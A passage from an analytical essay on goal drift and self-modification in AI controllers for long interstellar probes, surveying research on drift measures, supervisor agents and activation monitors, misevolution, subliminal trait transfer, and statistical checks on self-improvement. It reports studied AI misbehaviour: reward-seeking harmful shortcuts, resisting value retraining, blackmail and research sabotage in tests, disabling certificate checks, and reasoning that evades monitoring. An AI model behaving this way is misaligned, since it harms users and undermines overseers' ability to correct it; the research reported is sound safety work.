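Some of the drift in these experiments may be ordinary misunderstanding. GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when the system prompt explicitly told it to use the whole budget, including money tied up in existing stocks. With a vaguer prompt, it often kept some of the wrong stocks, which could have been either drift or a reasonable reading of the instructions. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) finds that researchers have no standard criterion for goal drift, and that telling it apart from acceptable adaptation is still an open problem.

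*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (Arjmandi, 2026) separates two failures that a single drift score combines. In *commitment drift*, the agent stops considering the goal when it acts. In *binding drift*, the agent still has the goal and still knows about the object concerned, but connects the goal to the wrong object. Suppose the survey controller decides to protect the film in one crack of the icy moon. If it stops consulting that decision and drills wherever is convenient, it has commitment drift. If it protects the neighbouring crack instead and drills into the film, it has binding drift. Binding drift differs from an ontological crisis because the controller's world model still contains both cracks.

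Arjmandi tested the distinction on agents playing puzzle games. A language model proposed goals, hypotheses and actions, while ordinary code kept the plan and accepted or rejected beliefs. One part of the code stored the current plan and presented it at each step. Another listed every active goal next to the objects it concerned. Arjmandi could turn off each part separately. A hidden program computed the plan the complete system would have followed, so that Arjmandi could score every version against it.

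With both the plan store and the list of goals and objects on, the agent never abandoned the plan and never acted on the wrong object. Turning off the plan store raised its abandonment score from 0.00 to 1.00, the maximum, but left its binding error at 0.00. Turning off only the list changed neither score.

These figures are less informative than they look. The agent without a plan store never saw the hidden plan, so its score of 1.00 shows mainly that it didn't arrive at the same plan unaided. Only two of the three runs in that condition produced a score. The binding error stayed at zero partly because other code checked which object each action hit, and Arjmandi accepts that the design prevents this kind of error from appearing. None of the 52 runs completed a level of any game.

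The distinction is still useful for designing a probe, because the two failures need different remedies. Code that presents the current plan before every action would help with commitment drift, but it could pair the right rule with the wrong crack. Preventing binding drift would require code that checks the target of each action against coordinates or some other measurement. Such code can also have faults. In one of Arjmandi's early runs, a bug credited 96 clicks to the wrong objects, which looked like drift although the agent had done nothing wrong.

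### Supervisors that intervene

Another remedy is a second AI that watches the first. In *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026) built a steering agent to supervise agents that search for answers to factual questions. It reads the question and the record so far, then quickly decides whether to intervene. If so, it reasons at greater length and writes guidance.

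They trained it by restarting tasks from the same midpoint, with and without various interventions, and rewarding interventions that led to better final answers. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and measure how closely the answers matched the correct ones:

| System | No supervisor | Untrained supervisor | Trained supervisor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One agent, about one intervention per task | 42.70 | 44.54 | 49.36 |
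| Five agents, supervised at every handover | 42.49 | 35.34 | 47.83 |

The untrained supervisor hurt the team of five, which took 24.1 turns per task instead of 9.2. After training, it helped. With a single agent, letting it intervene as often as possible raised the improvement from 6.66 points to 17.11. The same supervisor also helped three models it had never worked with, by 5.92 to 15.78 points, so a probe might not need a new supervisor for each successor.

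However, most of what Shen and colleagues call goal drift is wasted effort. In their example, an agent identifies the actress it needs and then searches for the same film three more times, but it doesn't start working towards a different goal. The models were also all small, and the training relied on questions with known answers.

A lone probe would have to carry its own supervisor, trained before launch. The makers could train it on thousands of simulated moons for which they had decided the right answer, but they couldn't include discoveries they had failed to imagine. The supervisor would depend on the same power supply as the controller and be exposed to the same radiation, and if it read the same log, it might develop the same faulty behavior.

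A monitor could look inside the controller's network instead of reading its log. *Goal-Drift Probes*, where "probe" means a simple classifier applied to a network's internal activity, tested this on a small language model doing simulated household tasks. About 99% of the time, the classifier gave a higher score to a run that would fail than to one that would succeed, three steps in advance. It predicted task failure, which can happen without a change of goal. Such a monitor would also need recalibrating whenever the controller's weights changed, and the AI probe would have to do that without help.

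### Hours of work and a thousand years

The best-known measure of how long a task AI agents can manage is the *time horizon*, published by the AI-evaluation non-profit METR. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the AI abilities most relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

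The horizon of any one model is uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a plausible systematic error in the times it takes humans to complete the tasks could shift METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. For example, if METR estimated a model's horizon at 20 hours, the true figure could be between about 9 and 46 hours. The estimated rate at which horizons double was much more stable.

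A time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, and doesn't show how long an agent can keep a goal. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for METR's original chart. At that rate, a horizon of 20 hours would reach a thousand working years in about five and a half years. An agent might then finish in a few weeks what would take one person a millennium, but this wouldn't show whether it could keep a goal for a thousand years of its own operation.

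The measure also works best on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and present models are weaker at tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than humans did, and that task may be closer than programming to deciding whether a brown film is alive.

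No experiment on goal drift approaches a millennium. The longest runs by Arike and colleagues covered about 18 simulated years in roughly 100,000 tokens of text. *Technical Report* (2025), an earlier version of their paper, advised against using the test to compare future models because it was too easy for the best one. *The Horizon Gap* describes runs of over 20 million tokens in Vending-Bench, a test in which an agent manages a simulated vending-machine business. A controller that processed only 100,000 tokens a day would, in a thousand years, process about 1,800 times as many as one of those Vending-Bench runs.

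The Vending-Bench runs are difficult to extrapolate because the agents did not get steadily worse. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a loop of confused behaviour, from which it rarely recovered. These breakdowns were not clearly related to how full the agent's record was. If each stretch of 20 million tokens carried even a 1% chance of such a breakdown, a controller would have about one chance in 90 million of avoiding one for a thousand years. A simple timer could restart a controller that had stopped making progress, but the restarted controller would have to work out what to do from the log of the one that had broken down.

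## Do present AI agents keep their goals when they change themselves?

The agents in the investment and vending-machine tests kept the same weights throughout, but a probe's controller would have to learn, record what it had learned, build new instruments and reorganise its own procedures. Developers already build agents that do these things on a small scale. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), Shao, Ren and colleagues measured how such changes affect an agent's safety.

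They divide an agent into four parts, θ = (M, mem, T, W). M is the model itself, including its weights. The others are its memory of past tasks, its tools, and its workflow, which is the series of steps it follows to produce an answer. After each task, an update rule f changes one or more of these parts:

θ′ = f(θ, τ, r)

Here τ is the record of what the agent did and r is the feedback it received. Shao and colleagues call it *misevolution* when such updates lead to unintended harm.

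Unlike Everitt and colleagues' realistic agents, these agents have no separate utility function for rating changes to themselves. The update rules mostly keep whatever improves performance on the tasks. Some language models have acted to keep their values from being retrained, but under these rules the model doesn't decide which changes are kept. The experiments therefore test whether trained values survive when nothing in the update protects them, not whether a realistic controller would protect its goal. Researchers can only judge whether the values survived by the agent's behaviour, usually by how often it refuses harmful requests.

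### New weights

In the Absolute-Zero method, a model generates its own coding problems and learns from trying to solve them. Shao and colleagues tested several Qwen models before and after this training, and all became less safe. They repeated the training for 200 steps, measuring safety every ten steps, and found that safety declined gradually. The training data contained nothing openly harmful.

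Another agent learned to operate a computer by practising on tasks like those it had recently failed. Before this training, it refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites. Afterwards it carried out the instructions and clicked on the sites. Obeying the harmful instructions looks like a change in values, but clicking on the phishing sites could also mean that the agent had lost the ability to recognise them.

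Shao and colleagues tried to repair one of the Absolute-Zero models with a short round of safety training. Its share of safe responses rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, which was still below its level before the self-training.

### New memories and workflows

An agent can become less safe without any change to its weights. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through a set of software problems three times and write down the strategies that helped. They then asked it for harmful code while it could see those strategies.

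In a separate experiment, a program called AFlow revised another agent's workflow 20 times to find the version that did best on coding problems. The best version produced three answers independently and then chose one. The choosing step favored detailed answers. For one harmful request, it rejected a program that only printed a message and chose one that actually communicated with an attacker's server, though nothing about the workflow itself looks dangerous.

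Both agents took the same safety test:

| | Before the change | After the change | After the repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New memories: harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| New memories: harmful requests carried out | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| New workflow: harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| New workflow: harmful requests carried out | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

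The repairs were extra instructions, one for the first agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself, and one for the choosing step to consider safety. Each recovered about a quarter of the lost refusals.

An agent can also learn from its memories to pursue high ratings at the expense of the people it serves. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in which an agent could see how its past actions had turned out before it answered a new request. In one of them, a medical agent whose reassuring answers had been well received told a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro all chose the harmful shortcut in more than 60% of cases, but no model did so without the memories. Instructing the models to treat memories as references reduced the average rate from 71.8% to 51.4%.

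This kind of decline can be sudden. A simulated customer-service agent behaved steadily for 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 it had learned to associate refunds with good ratings and had become much less safe. The survey probe might skip sterilising its drill once, in an emergency, and complete its best survey so far. If its memory linked the two events, it might skip the step again.

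Experience can also make an agent less cautious or too cautious. Pu and colleagues describe a web agent with fixed weights that took more unsafe actions after it accumulated memories of ordinary completed tasks. Memories of refusals made it safer but also led it to refuse legitimate requests. A probe that surveyed lifeless planets for 3,000 years would have memories almost entirely of harmless landings, which might make it less cautious.

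### New tools

Shao and colleagues tested how agents write and reuse tools by giving them 25 pairs of tasks. An agent might write a tool for unpacking archive files in the first task, then reuse it in the second on an archive rigged to write outside its proper folder. Across eight models, the agents handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time on average, with rates from 56% to 76%. Sometimes the tool was faulty, and sometimes the agent used a sound tool carelessly.

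These figures don't show that the agents' values changed, because there was no earlier safety level to compare them with. An agent that had never built a tool before might have been just as careless. But the figures do show how a reasonable decision can become dangerous when conditions change. For example, the survey probe could design a drill for dead rock and leave out the sterilising stage. If the controller finds the design in its files 2,000 years later, it may use the drill on an ocean world.

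Shao and colleagues suggest scanning every new tool for faults and having a second model check it again before each new use, but they didn't test this. They tested a fix for a related problem, in which agents adopted software from the internet that contained hidden malicious code. The best model refused only 7.28% of such software, but refused 69% when prompted to judge whether the software was safe.

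Such instructions looked less promising in a follow-up from the same Shanghai laboratory. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues examined memory and tools again in newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Agents still took harmful shortcuts and reused tools unsafely at significant rates, and safety reminders gave only superficial protection. But agents that took part in Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, did not seem to become less safe. The two teams share several members, so this is not an independent replication.

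### Repeated updates

Over a 10,000-year voyage, a controller might go through 200 hardware replacements and far more software changes, so small changes to its goals could add up. In *SAHOO* (2026), Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues had a small language model, Qwen3-8B, improve its work on 189 tasks for up to 20 cycles each. The tasks were split equally between coding, mathematics and questions that tested whether the model answered truthfully.

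They measured drift with an index that combined four kinds of change in the model's output:

drift = 0.38 × meaning + 0.29 × statistical distribution + 0.21 × structure + 0.12 × vocabulary

The weights came from a small trial, which also set a danger threshold of 0.44. Average drift stayed below this threshold, at 0.32 for coding, 0.33 for mathematics and 0.35 for truthfulness. Quality rose by 18.3% in coding and 16.8% in mathematics, but only 3.8% in truthfulness. The model broke none of its rules in coding or mathematics but broke them 170 times in the truthfulness tasks, and more than half of these violations were fabrications.

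These results offer limited reassurance, partly because the experiment stopped any task whose drift exceeded the threshold, which helped keep the averages low. An answer's meaning may also change because the answer has become more accurate, so the index doesn't specifically measure drift from a goal. The cycles appear to have changed the model's answers but not its weights, so this is a weak test of self-modification. The paper also gives two incompatible figures, 27.5% and 91.5%, for the share of tasks that settled within the cycle limit.

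*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) is a more direct test because it changes the weights. In self-distillation, a model learns from its own outputs. Aligned models became misaligned even though they were trained only on safe answers, and the damage could build up over successive rounds. The study does not show whether the same would happen if the model selected its training data to improve at coding, but the decline of the Absolute-Zero models suggests that it might.

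Researchers have tested longer chains of updates, but mainly to measure gains in ability. Pu and colleagues list an agent that edited its own code 15 times, agents that passed on tools and notes for 20 or 40 rounds, and a system called Hyperagents that ran for 100 search steps. These counts are not comparable, since one search step may change much less than one round of training. Hyperagents is the most relevant to a probe because it can also rewrite the procedure that produces its improvements.

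Pu and colleagues also describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno in which a bad change persisted in Hyperagents. Some of the system's practice tasks involved servers whose security certificates no outside authority had vouched for. Programs check certificates to confirm that they have reached the right server, but the system responded to these tasks by adding a permanent instruction to skip the check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, and they kept doing so after more rounds of improvement on practice tasks without such certificates.

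Such changes are also hard to remove. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) explains that an unsafe effect may be spread across many weights and carried through several stages of training. Engineers can trace which data or earlier models probably caused it, but correcting it may damage useful abilities or leave traces in later versions. If a controller discovered in year 6,000 a fault from year 2,000, restoring the older version would erase 4,000 years of learning.

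Updates can also make a model safer if safety is one of the conditions for accepting them. *ReSI* (2026) uses automated research to propose safety improvements to a model. It rejects any candidate that follows instructions less well or refuses too many harmless requests, then starts the next round from the safest of the rest. The search procedure and the tests stay the same throughout. Pu and colleagues tested four models, which went through only one to three accepted rounds each.

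Fixed tests seem to matter. In another system that Pu and colleagues describe, the tests evolved along with the agent's skills. When the researchers removed the fixed reference points that anchored those tests, one test began to pass almost everything.

Chains this short can easily miss a risk that would ruin a long mission. Suppose each rebuild has a 1% chance of losing the survey probe's rule about living worlds. A test of 15 rebuilds would show no loss 86% of the time, but the rule would have only a 13% chance of lasting through 200 rebuilds. For the rule to have a 99% chance of lasting that long, the risk per rebuild would have to be about one in 20,000. The makers would need to see about 60,000 rebuilds without a failure to be 95% confident that the risk was that low.

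They could run many of those rebuilds before launch, because a chain of software updates doesn't have to take centuries. But the estimate would apply only to the conditions they simulated.

### Lessons from a predecessor

A controller might train its successor on data it had produced, such as descriptions of rocks or readings from a pump. If the controller's preferences had drifted, it could pass them on even if the data never mentioned them. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported such an effect and named it subliminal learning. They prompted a language model to favor a particular animal and had it continue lists of numbers. A second model trained only on those numbers sometimes acquired the same preference.

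In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues investigated when a student model picks up a trait from its teacher's lists of numbers. For each experiment they generated 10,000 lists and kept only those made up entirely of three-digit numbers and separators. The teacher and the student started as the same model, so the results don't show whether a trait would pass between unrelated models. They are therefore relevant to a probe whose new controller starts as a copy of the present one, but may not apply if the new controller has an entirely different design.

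The effect depended heavily on the training method. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, is a cheap way to train a model that leaves each original table of weights W₀ alone and adds a correction to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r) × BA

B and A are two much smaller tables, α sets the size of the correction, and the rank r limits how complicated the correction can be. Models that loved cats passed on their preference best at rank 8, and models that loved eagles did so best at rank 64. Models that loved dolphins didn't pass on their preference at any rank. The effect was weak or absent at very low or very high ranks, and it disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights in the ordinary way.

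The effect also depended on the student's standing instructions. In one experiment, the instructions used in training told the student that it was ChatGPT. When the test used the same instructions, 97.9% of the student's answers about its favourite animal mentioned wolves. With no standing instructions, the figure was 13.0%, close to the 8.9% of a model without the training. When the instructions told the student that it was Qwen, the figure was 0.9%.

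Nief and colleagues conclude that this is an unreliable way to pass on a trait, but they studied only models with public weights. Cloud and colleagues had reliably found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's training service, and OpenAI doesn't explain how that service trains its models.

The dependence on context could both help and harm a probe. A controller could probably avoid passing on most hidden traits by training all of its successor's weights and varying the instructions. But any trait that did get through might appear only in conditions like those of the training. The successor could then pass a safety test worded differently from the training and still show the trait in everyday work. Inspecting the training data would not reveal the trait, because the data would contain only numbers.

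Openly bad training data is a separate danger. Liu and colleagues found that a training set with as little as 1–5% misaligned samples could make a model dishonest in unrelated subjects. If a drifted controller wrote a few dishonest survey reports among thousands of accurate ones, a successor trained on them might become dishonest in other tasks too.

A flawed model can produce training data that improves a model if it has a good text to follow. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on conversations about ethical dilemmas. The same model had written the answers and then revised them to fit Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how Claude should behave and why. When the researchers left out the final revision, the trained model's rate of misbehaviour was about 19 times as high.

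A probe's makers could send a similar document, and each controller could use it to correct the lessons it wrote for the next. Every successor would then have a source for the launch goal that didn't depend on all its predecessors. But each controller would still have to interpret the document, so a change in how it understood "harm" could affect the lessons.

### Values in new settings

A successor's values also have to work in situations that its training didn't include. Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations in which the model had no tools. According to Kutasov and colleagues, this had been enough for models that mainly talked to people, but not when the model worked as an agent that could send emails and take other actions, even though the relevant values were the same.

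Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas similar to its blackmail test, and the model's rate of blackmail fell almost to zero, but the training did not fix the underlying problem. In situations far from that training, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5, although the two models would have seemed about equally safe to engineers who looked only at the blackmail test.

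Broader training carried over better to new situations. In one experiment, training a model on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced its rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although this material wasn't about blackmail. Adding descriptions of tools to ordinary safety exercises also helped, even though the model never needed the tools.

Kutasov and colleagues also found that the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through further training by trial and error. This is encouraging for a controller that keeps learning, but that further training was meant to make the model less harmful. The survey controller would mostly learn geology and pump maintenance, which is more like the training that made the Absolute-Zero models less safe.

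Claude's good behaviour also depended partly on its name. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 was considerably more likely to sabotage research when the scenario gave the AI a different name. After the constitution training, models still answered differently when asked what Claude thought than when asked what "you" thought. A probe's controller might similarly act on its values less consistently after it had rebuilt its hardware, changed its role and stopped resembling the character in its training.

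By December 2026, Anthropic's own researchers were still cautious about how well such training works. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some methods generalise much better than others. They worked mainly with small and medium-sized models and say they have no systematic evidence about larger ones.

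AI systems can now do some of this repair work themselves, as a probe's controller would have to. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude worked to correct ten kinds of failure in models, including deception, flattery and violations of privacy, one at a time. For each, it searched the literature, proposed methods and data, and trained the model. It found changes that improved the target scores for all ten without reducing the model's abilities.

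But people had already chosen the ten failures and built tests for them. A probe's makers could not send a test for something they had never imagined, such as the brown film. The controller could write new tests, but if its goals no longer covered such things, it would have little reason to test for them.

It could also examine how a successor reached its decisions, which might reveal a bad motive behind a good answer. The easiest way is to read the successor's written reasoning, but Lindsey reports that this is becoming less dependable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team is working on ways to inspect a model's internal activity directly. On a probe, the controller recalibrating these methods for each successor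 might itself have drifted.

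## How much can a probe adapt and stay faithful?

A controller that never changed itself would avoid the dangers of self-modification, but it might not survive the voyage. Eubanks asks how adaptable a self-copying probe should be. Such a probe builds its copies from whatever raw material it finds, so in principle it could alter any part of its design. If copies vary, the fleet may evolve. Eubanks thinks this might happen before any probe reached another star, and that the descendants might even return to compete with their makers. If engineers remove the tendency to vary, the probe can't cope with conditions they didn't foresee. There may be no level of adaptability that avoids both problems.

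Eubanks offers this as a possibility without calculating it, but illustrates the difficulty with a simple game. On each turn the environment is favourable, deadly or neutral, and a player decides whether to act before finding out which. Suppose a player notices that odd-numbered turns are favourable and acts on all of them, but turn 999 is deadly and everyone who acts dies. A large, varied population survives because some of its members happened not to act on that turn, while a single player survives only by working out the deeper rule from other evidence.

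A fleet could guard against unforeseen conditions by having copies that behave differently, but those copies may also differ in their goals. A lone probe has to adapt by learning instead. The conflict between adapting and staying faithful is less severe if the makers can let some parts of a probe change while keeping others fixed, because they then don't have to choose one level of adaptability for the whole probe.

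### The Explorer and the Philosopher

Hein and Baxter express the cost of not adapting in a formula. They rate an agent π by how well it would achieve various goals in various environments:

Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) × γ(g, μ) × V(π, μ, g)

Here μ is an environment and ν(μ) is its weight, or how likely the probe is to meet it. Each goal g has a weight γ, and V is the probe's expected success at that goal in that environment. If a survey probe with one goal has a 60% chance of finding a system like our own, where it would score 0.9, and a 40% chance of finding one where it would score 0, then Π is 0.54.

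An Explorer relies on what it learned from the solar system. Let sim be the similarity between the environments it may meet, ν, and those of the solar system, ν₀, with 1 meaning that they are identical. Then

Π(Explorer) → 0 as sim(ν, ν₀) → 0.

This is closer to an assumption than a result, because Hein and Baxter assume that a pre-trained network earns almost nothing far outside its training conditions. Some skills carry over better. For example, agents trained on CoinRun still jumped and dodged competently after researchers moved the coin.

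In the same notation, their claim that a Philosopher built as a Gödel machine would do at least as well as an Explorer becomes Π(Philosopher) ≥ Π(Explorer). This fits badly with their suggestion that such a Philosopher could even set its own goals. V measures success at a given goal, so a Philosopher that had replaced its launch goal could score worse on that goal than an Explorer that had kept it. The inequality holds only if every redesign keeps the launch goal intact, or at least serves it.

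Extra freedom can also do harm even if the probe's goals don't drift. In one of Hein and Baxter's examples, an Explorer that can make its own parts builds a larger aperture for its telescope. The new part shifts the craft's centre of mass, so the craft burns more fuel and doesn't last as long.

A probe that copies itself has to adapt, though, because asteroids, comets and moons differ in composition. Marinko (2026) points out in *A Metallurgist’s Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* that methods for concentrating ore on Earth depend on gravity, water or air. Electrostatic and magnetic methods might replace them on an asteroid, but nobody has shown that they work there on an industrial scale. Hein and Baxter suggest choosing processes that work on many materials, such as sintering, which fuses powder by heating it. These processes might make weaker products than specialised processes would,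 but the probe would need fewer redesigns.

### Ten crises and a thousand redesigns

Suppose, for illustration, that each redesign of a probe's controller has a 0.1% chance of corrupting its goal. The chance that the goal is still intact after n redesigns is 0.999ⁿ, which is 99% after ten redesigns and 37% after 1,000. A controller that redesigned itself once a decade would reach 1,000 redesigns in 10,000 years.

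Suppose a probe never changes and faces ten crises, each with a 20% chance of ending the mission. One might be a kind of memory damage that its old error correction can't handle. The probe's chance of surviving all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

If a redesign made for a particular crisis removed the danger completely, a probe could redesign itself once for each of ten crises and finish the mission faithfully 99% of the time. These numbers leave a wide middle ground, but it disappears if redesigns are more dangerous. With a 20% chance of corruption each time, ten redesigns would leave the probe faithful only 11% of the time, no better than never changing.

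To work out when a single redesign is worth its risk, we can assign a value of 1 to a probe that finishes with its goal intact, 0 to a dead probe and −k to a corrupted one. Let c be the chance that the crisis destroys an unchanged probe, and e the chance that the redesign corrupts the goal.

- Leaving the controller alone is worth 1 − c.
- Redesigning it is worth (1 − e) − ek, which equals 1 − e(1 + k).

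So the redesign is worthwhile if c > e(1 + k).

If a corrupted probe is no worse than a dead one, k is 0 and the rule is c > e, so the controller should redesign itself whenever the crisis is more dangerous than the redesign. A 0.1% risk is worth taking to remove a 20% danger, but not for a routine upgrade that removes a 0.05% danger.

The danger of destruction needed to justify a redesign rises quickly with k, the ratio of the harm a corrupted probe does to the good a successful one does. The danger must exceed 1.1% when k is 10 and 10.1% when k is 100. When k is 1,000, even certain destruction doesn't justify a redesign, and the controller should let the probe be destroyed. These thresholds assume that the crisis is the last one. If more crises lie ahead, a faithful probe can be expected to do less good, so the danger must be greater still.

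The next table applies the same values to the whole voyage. It assumes that both policies of redesign deal with all ten crises.

| Policy | Faithful at the end | Value if k = 0 | Value if k = 10 | Value if k = 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never redesign | 11% | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Redesign ten times | 99% | 0.99 | 0.89 | −0.01 |
| Redesign 1,000 times | 37% | 0.37 | −5.96 | −62.9 |

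Ten redesigns are better than none until k reaches about 89, but a thousand are worse than none once k passes about 0.4. Frequent redesign is therefore a poor policy even if a corrupted probe does only moderate harm.

### How bad is a corrupted probe?

The size of k depends mostly on what the probe can do. A corrupted probe that can't copy itself might contaminate a few oceans, but one that can copy itself passes the fault on, and after eighteen doublings 262,144 probes would have it. According to Wiley, Sagan and Newman feared that a mutation might lead such probes to wipe out their makers' home planet. For a fleet like that, k could be far higher than any value in the table.

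Makers could reduce k by limiting what a corrupted probe can do. *To evolve or not to evolve*, a design study for self-copying machines on the Moon, combines error-correcting codes with two kill switches, one of which involves materials at the lunar south pole, including tungsten and cobalt. An interstellar probe would need a limit that worked without anyone nearby, and the parts it can't make might provide one. According to Marinko, a NASA study assumed that a self-copying machine could make about 90–96% of its parts and would receive the rest, known as "vitamins", from home. These are the hardest parts to make, such as semiconductors, precision bearings and sensors. If a probe left with enough chips for five copies and no means of making more, neither it nor a corrupted descendant could build a sixth.

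The same shortage would limit repairs, because a probe that had used its last spare chip couldn't replace a failed computer. This safeguard therefore increases c as it reduces k.

### Fixing the goal and letting the world model learn

Makers could permanently fix the goal and the code that applies it, and let only the world model change. The controller could then keep revising its maps and its understanding of chemistry and of how its own pumps work. In the terms of the calculation, it could learn for 10,000 years without any redesign of its goal.

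The main objection is the ontological crisis, in which the probe replaces its world model and something has to reconnect the goal to the new one. Fixed code for this may fail on concepts that nobody foresaw, but if the code can learn, the makers have not really fixed the goal.

Learning also needs limits, because a model flexible enough to fit any past data may fail on new data. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* proposes accepting a new model only if it beats the old one on fresh data by a set margin and its complexity stays below a cap that depends on how much data the learner has.

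Under this rule, a survey controller with twelve planets in its records could use only fairly simple theories of life, while one with a thousand planets could use richer ones. The cap might exclude the correct theory until the probe had collected enough data, and a crisis might come first. The guarantee also assumes that all the data come from one unchanging source, which is doubtful for a probe that moves from star to star. (A realistic controller might have its own reasons to switch off some of its learning, which no cap would prevent.)

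*To evolve or not to evolve* takes the opposite approach and prevents all learning by fixing the weights of the machines' neural networks. That may suit a mining robot on the Moon, which engineers can replace with a better one. An interstellar probe with fixed weights would be an Explorer and have the weakness that Hein and Baxter's formula describes.

### Redesigning rarely

A controller could also keep the power to redesign itself but use it sparingly. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the Gödel machine's proofs with tests that share a lifetime budget for errors. If the budget is 5%, the kth proposed change gets a share of 5%/(k(k + 1)), which is 2.5% for the first, 0.83% for the second and 0.045% for the tenth. Each test must be strict enough that the probability of a useless or harmful change passing is no more than its share. The shares never add up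 to more than 5%, however many changes the controller tests, so its chance of ever accepting a bad change is at most 5%.

On a probe, a failed or interrupted test must still use up its share of the budget, and the controller must not be able to alter the tests or the budget record.

Wu and colleagues tried the method on a program that estimates areas under curves and can choose how finely to divide them. They ran it 2,000 times, with 40 proposed changes in each run:

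| Rule for accepting changes | Runs with at least one bad change | Problems solved at the end | Comparisons needed per run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quick screening | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Lifetime budget | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |

Rejecting every change was perfectly safe but by far the least useful option. The lifetime budget gave the program nearly all the benefit of changing, but used about nine times the resources of quick screening. The extra resources were not always worthwhile, because when the program had to be more precise, quick screening also made no mistakes and reached the same result. A plain 5% limit on each test did as well as the budget with slightly fewer resources, though it offers no guarantee over a whole lifetime.

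The tests get harder to pass as the budget runs down. In a simulation by Wu and colleagues, a modest but real improvement had a 29% chance of passing a test with a 5% limit. With the same amount of evidence but the stricter limit for the tenth test, its chance was under 5%. A controller that used its early allowance on convenient upgrades might therefore reject the redesign it needed in year 8,000. The makers could reserve part of the budget for emergencies, but they would have to guess how many there would be.

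The more basic objection to this design is that it protects only a score. Wu and colleagues guarantee, with high probability, that each accepted change improves the measure the makers declared. If that measure counts correctly classified planets, a change could legitimately pass the test and still make the controller more likely to land on a planet with life.

### How many good changes can a test let through?

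Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, derives a limit on any check that sorts changes into safe and unsafe by their measured features. The difficulty is that safe and unsafe changes can look alike. Suppose each change gets a score, and that both kinds of change have bell-shaped distributions of scores. Let d be the distance between their averages, measured in standard deviations. Let N be the number of proposals, and B the total risk of wrong acceptances, added up over all of them. If all N proposals were good, the best possible check could expect to accept

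N × Φ(Φ⁻¹(B/N) + d)

of them, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below x.

With d = 1 and B = 1, that is about 18 good changes out of 1,000 and 87 out of a million. A total risk of B = 1 is also far too lax for a probe. With B = 0.01, the formula gives about half a good change out of 1,000 and two out of a million, so a controller with such a check would hardly differ from one that never changed.

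But the result depends heavily on the test's quality. With B still at 0.01, a test with d = 3 could accept about 100 good changes out of 1,000, and one with d = 5 about 770. Scrivens reports measured separations of only 0.06 to 0.09 in three physical systems, so tests that good may be hard to build. The formula suggests makers would gain far more from improving the test than from letting the controller propose more changes.

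Scrivens also proves that if the permitted risk at the nth proposal shrinks in proportion to 1/nᵖ for some p greater than 1, such as 1/n², the expected number of good changes accepted over an endless future is finite. A probe on such a schedule would eventually stop improving. The proof does not cover some schedules in which the risk shrinks more slowly but still adds up to a finite total. Under those, the best possible check might stay safe and accept improvements forever. On a mission of fixed length, the formula above sets the limit whatever the schedule.

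### Restricting which changes are possible

The limit does not apply if the controller can only make changes within a region that engineers have already proved safe. Scrivens gives a construction for a machine that must avoid obstacles. Suppose the survey probe's path misses every obstacle by at least 10 kilometres, and a proof shows that each unit of change in its steering settings moves the path by at most 2 kilometres. Any change of less than 5 units is then safe, and the controller can make it without testing it or using any of its risk allowance.

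Scrivens tried this on GPT-2, a small language model. A change counted as safe if the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its normal value. All 50 changes tried inside the region were safe. Only 8 of the 100 tried outside it were unsafe, so the rule would have rejected 92 safe changes to avoid those 8. The size of the region was also an estimate with a safety margin, because a strict proof is not yet possible for a model of that size.

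But the makers have to draw the boundary before they know what the probe will need, and a new way to correct memory errors might lie well outside it. No one knows how to draw such a boundary around a goal, either. The steering example works because a distance in kilometres measures the danger, and there is no similar measure of how far a change in a network's weights shifts what the network treats as harm. Proof-based checks could restrict only the software around the network.

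### Launching directly

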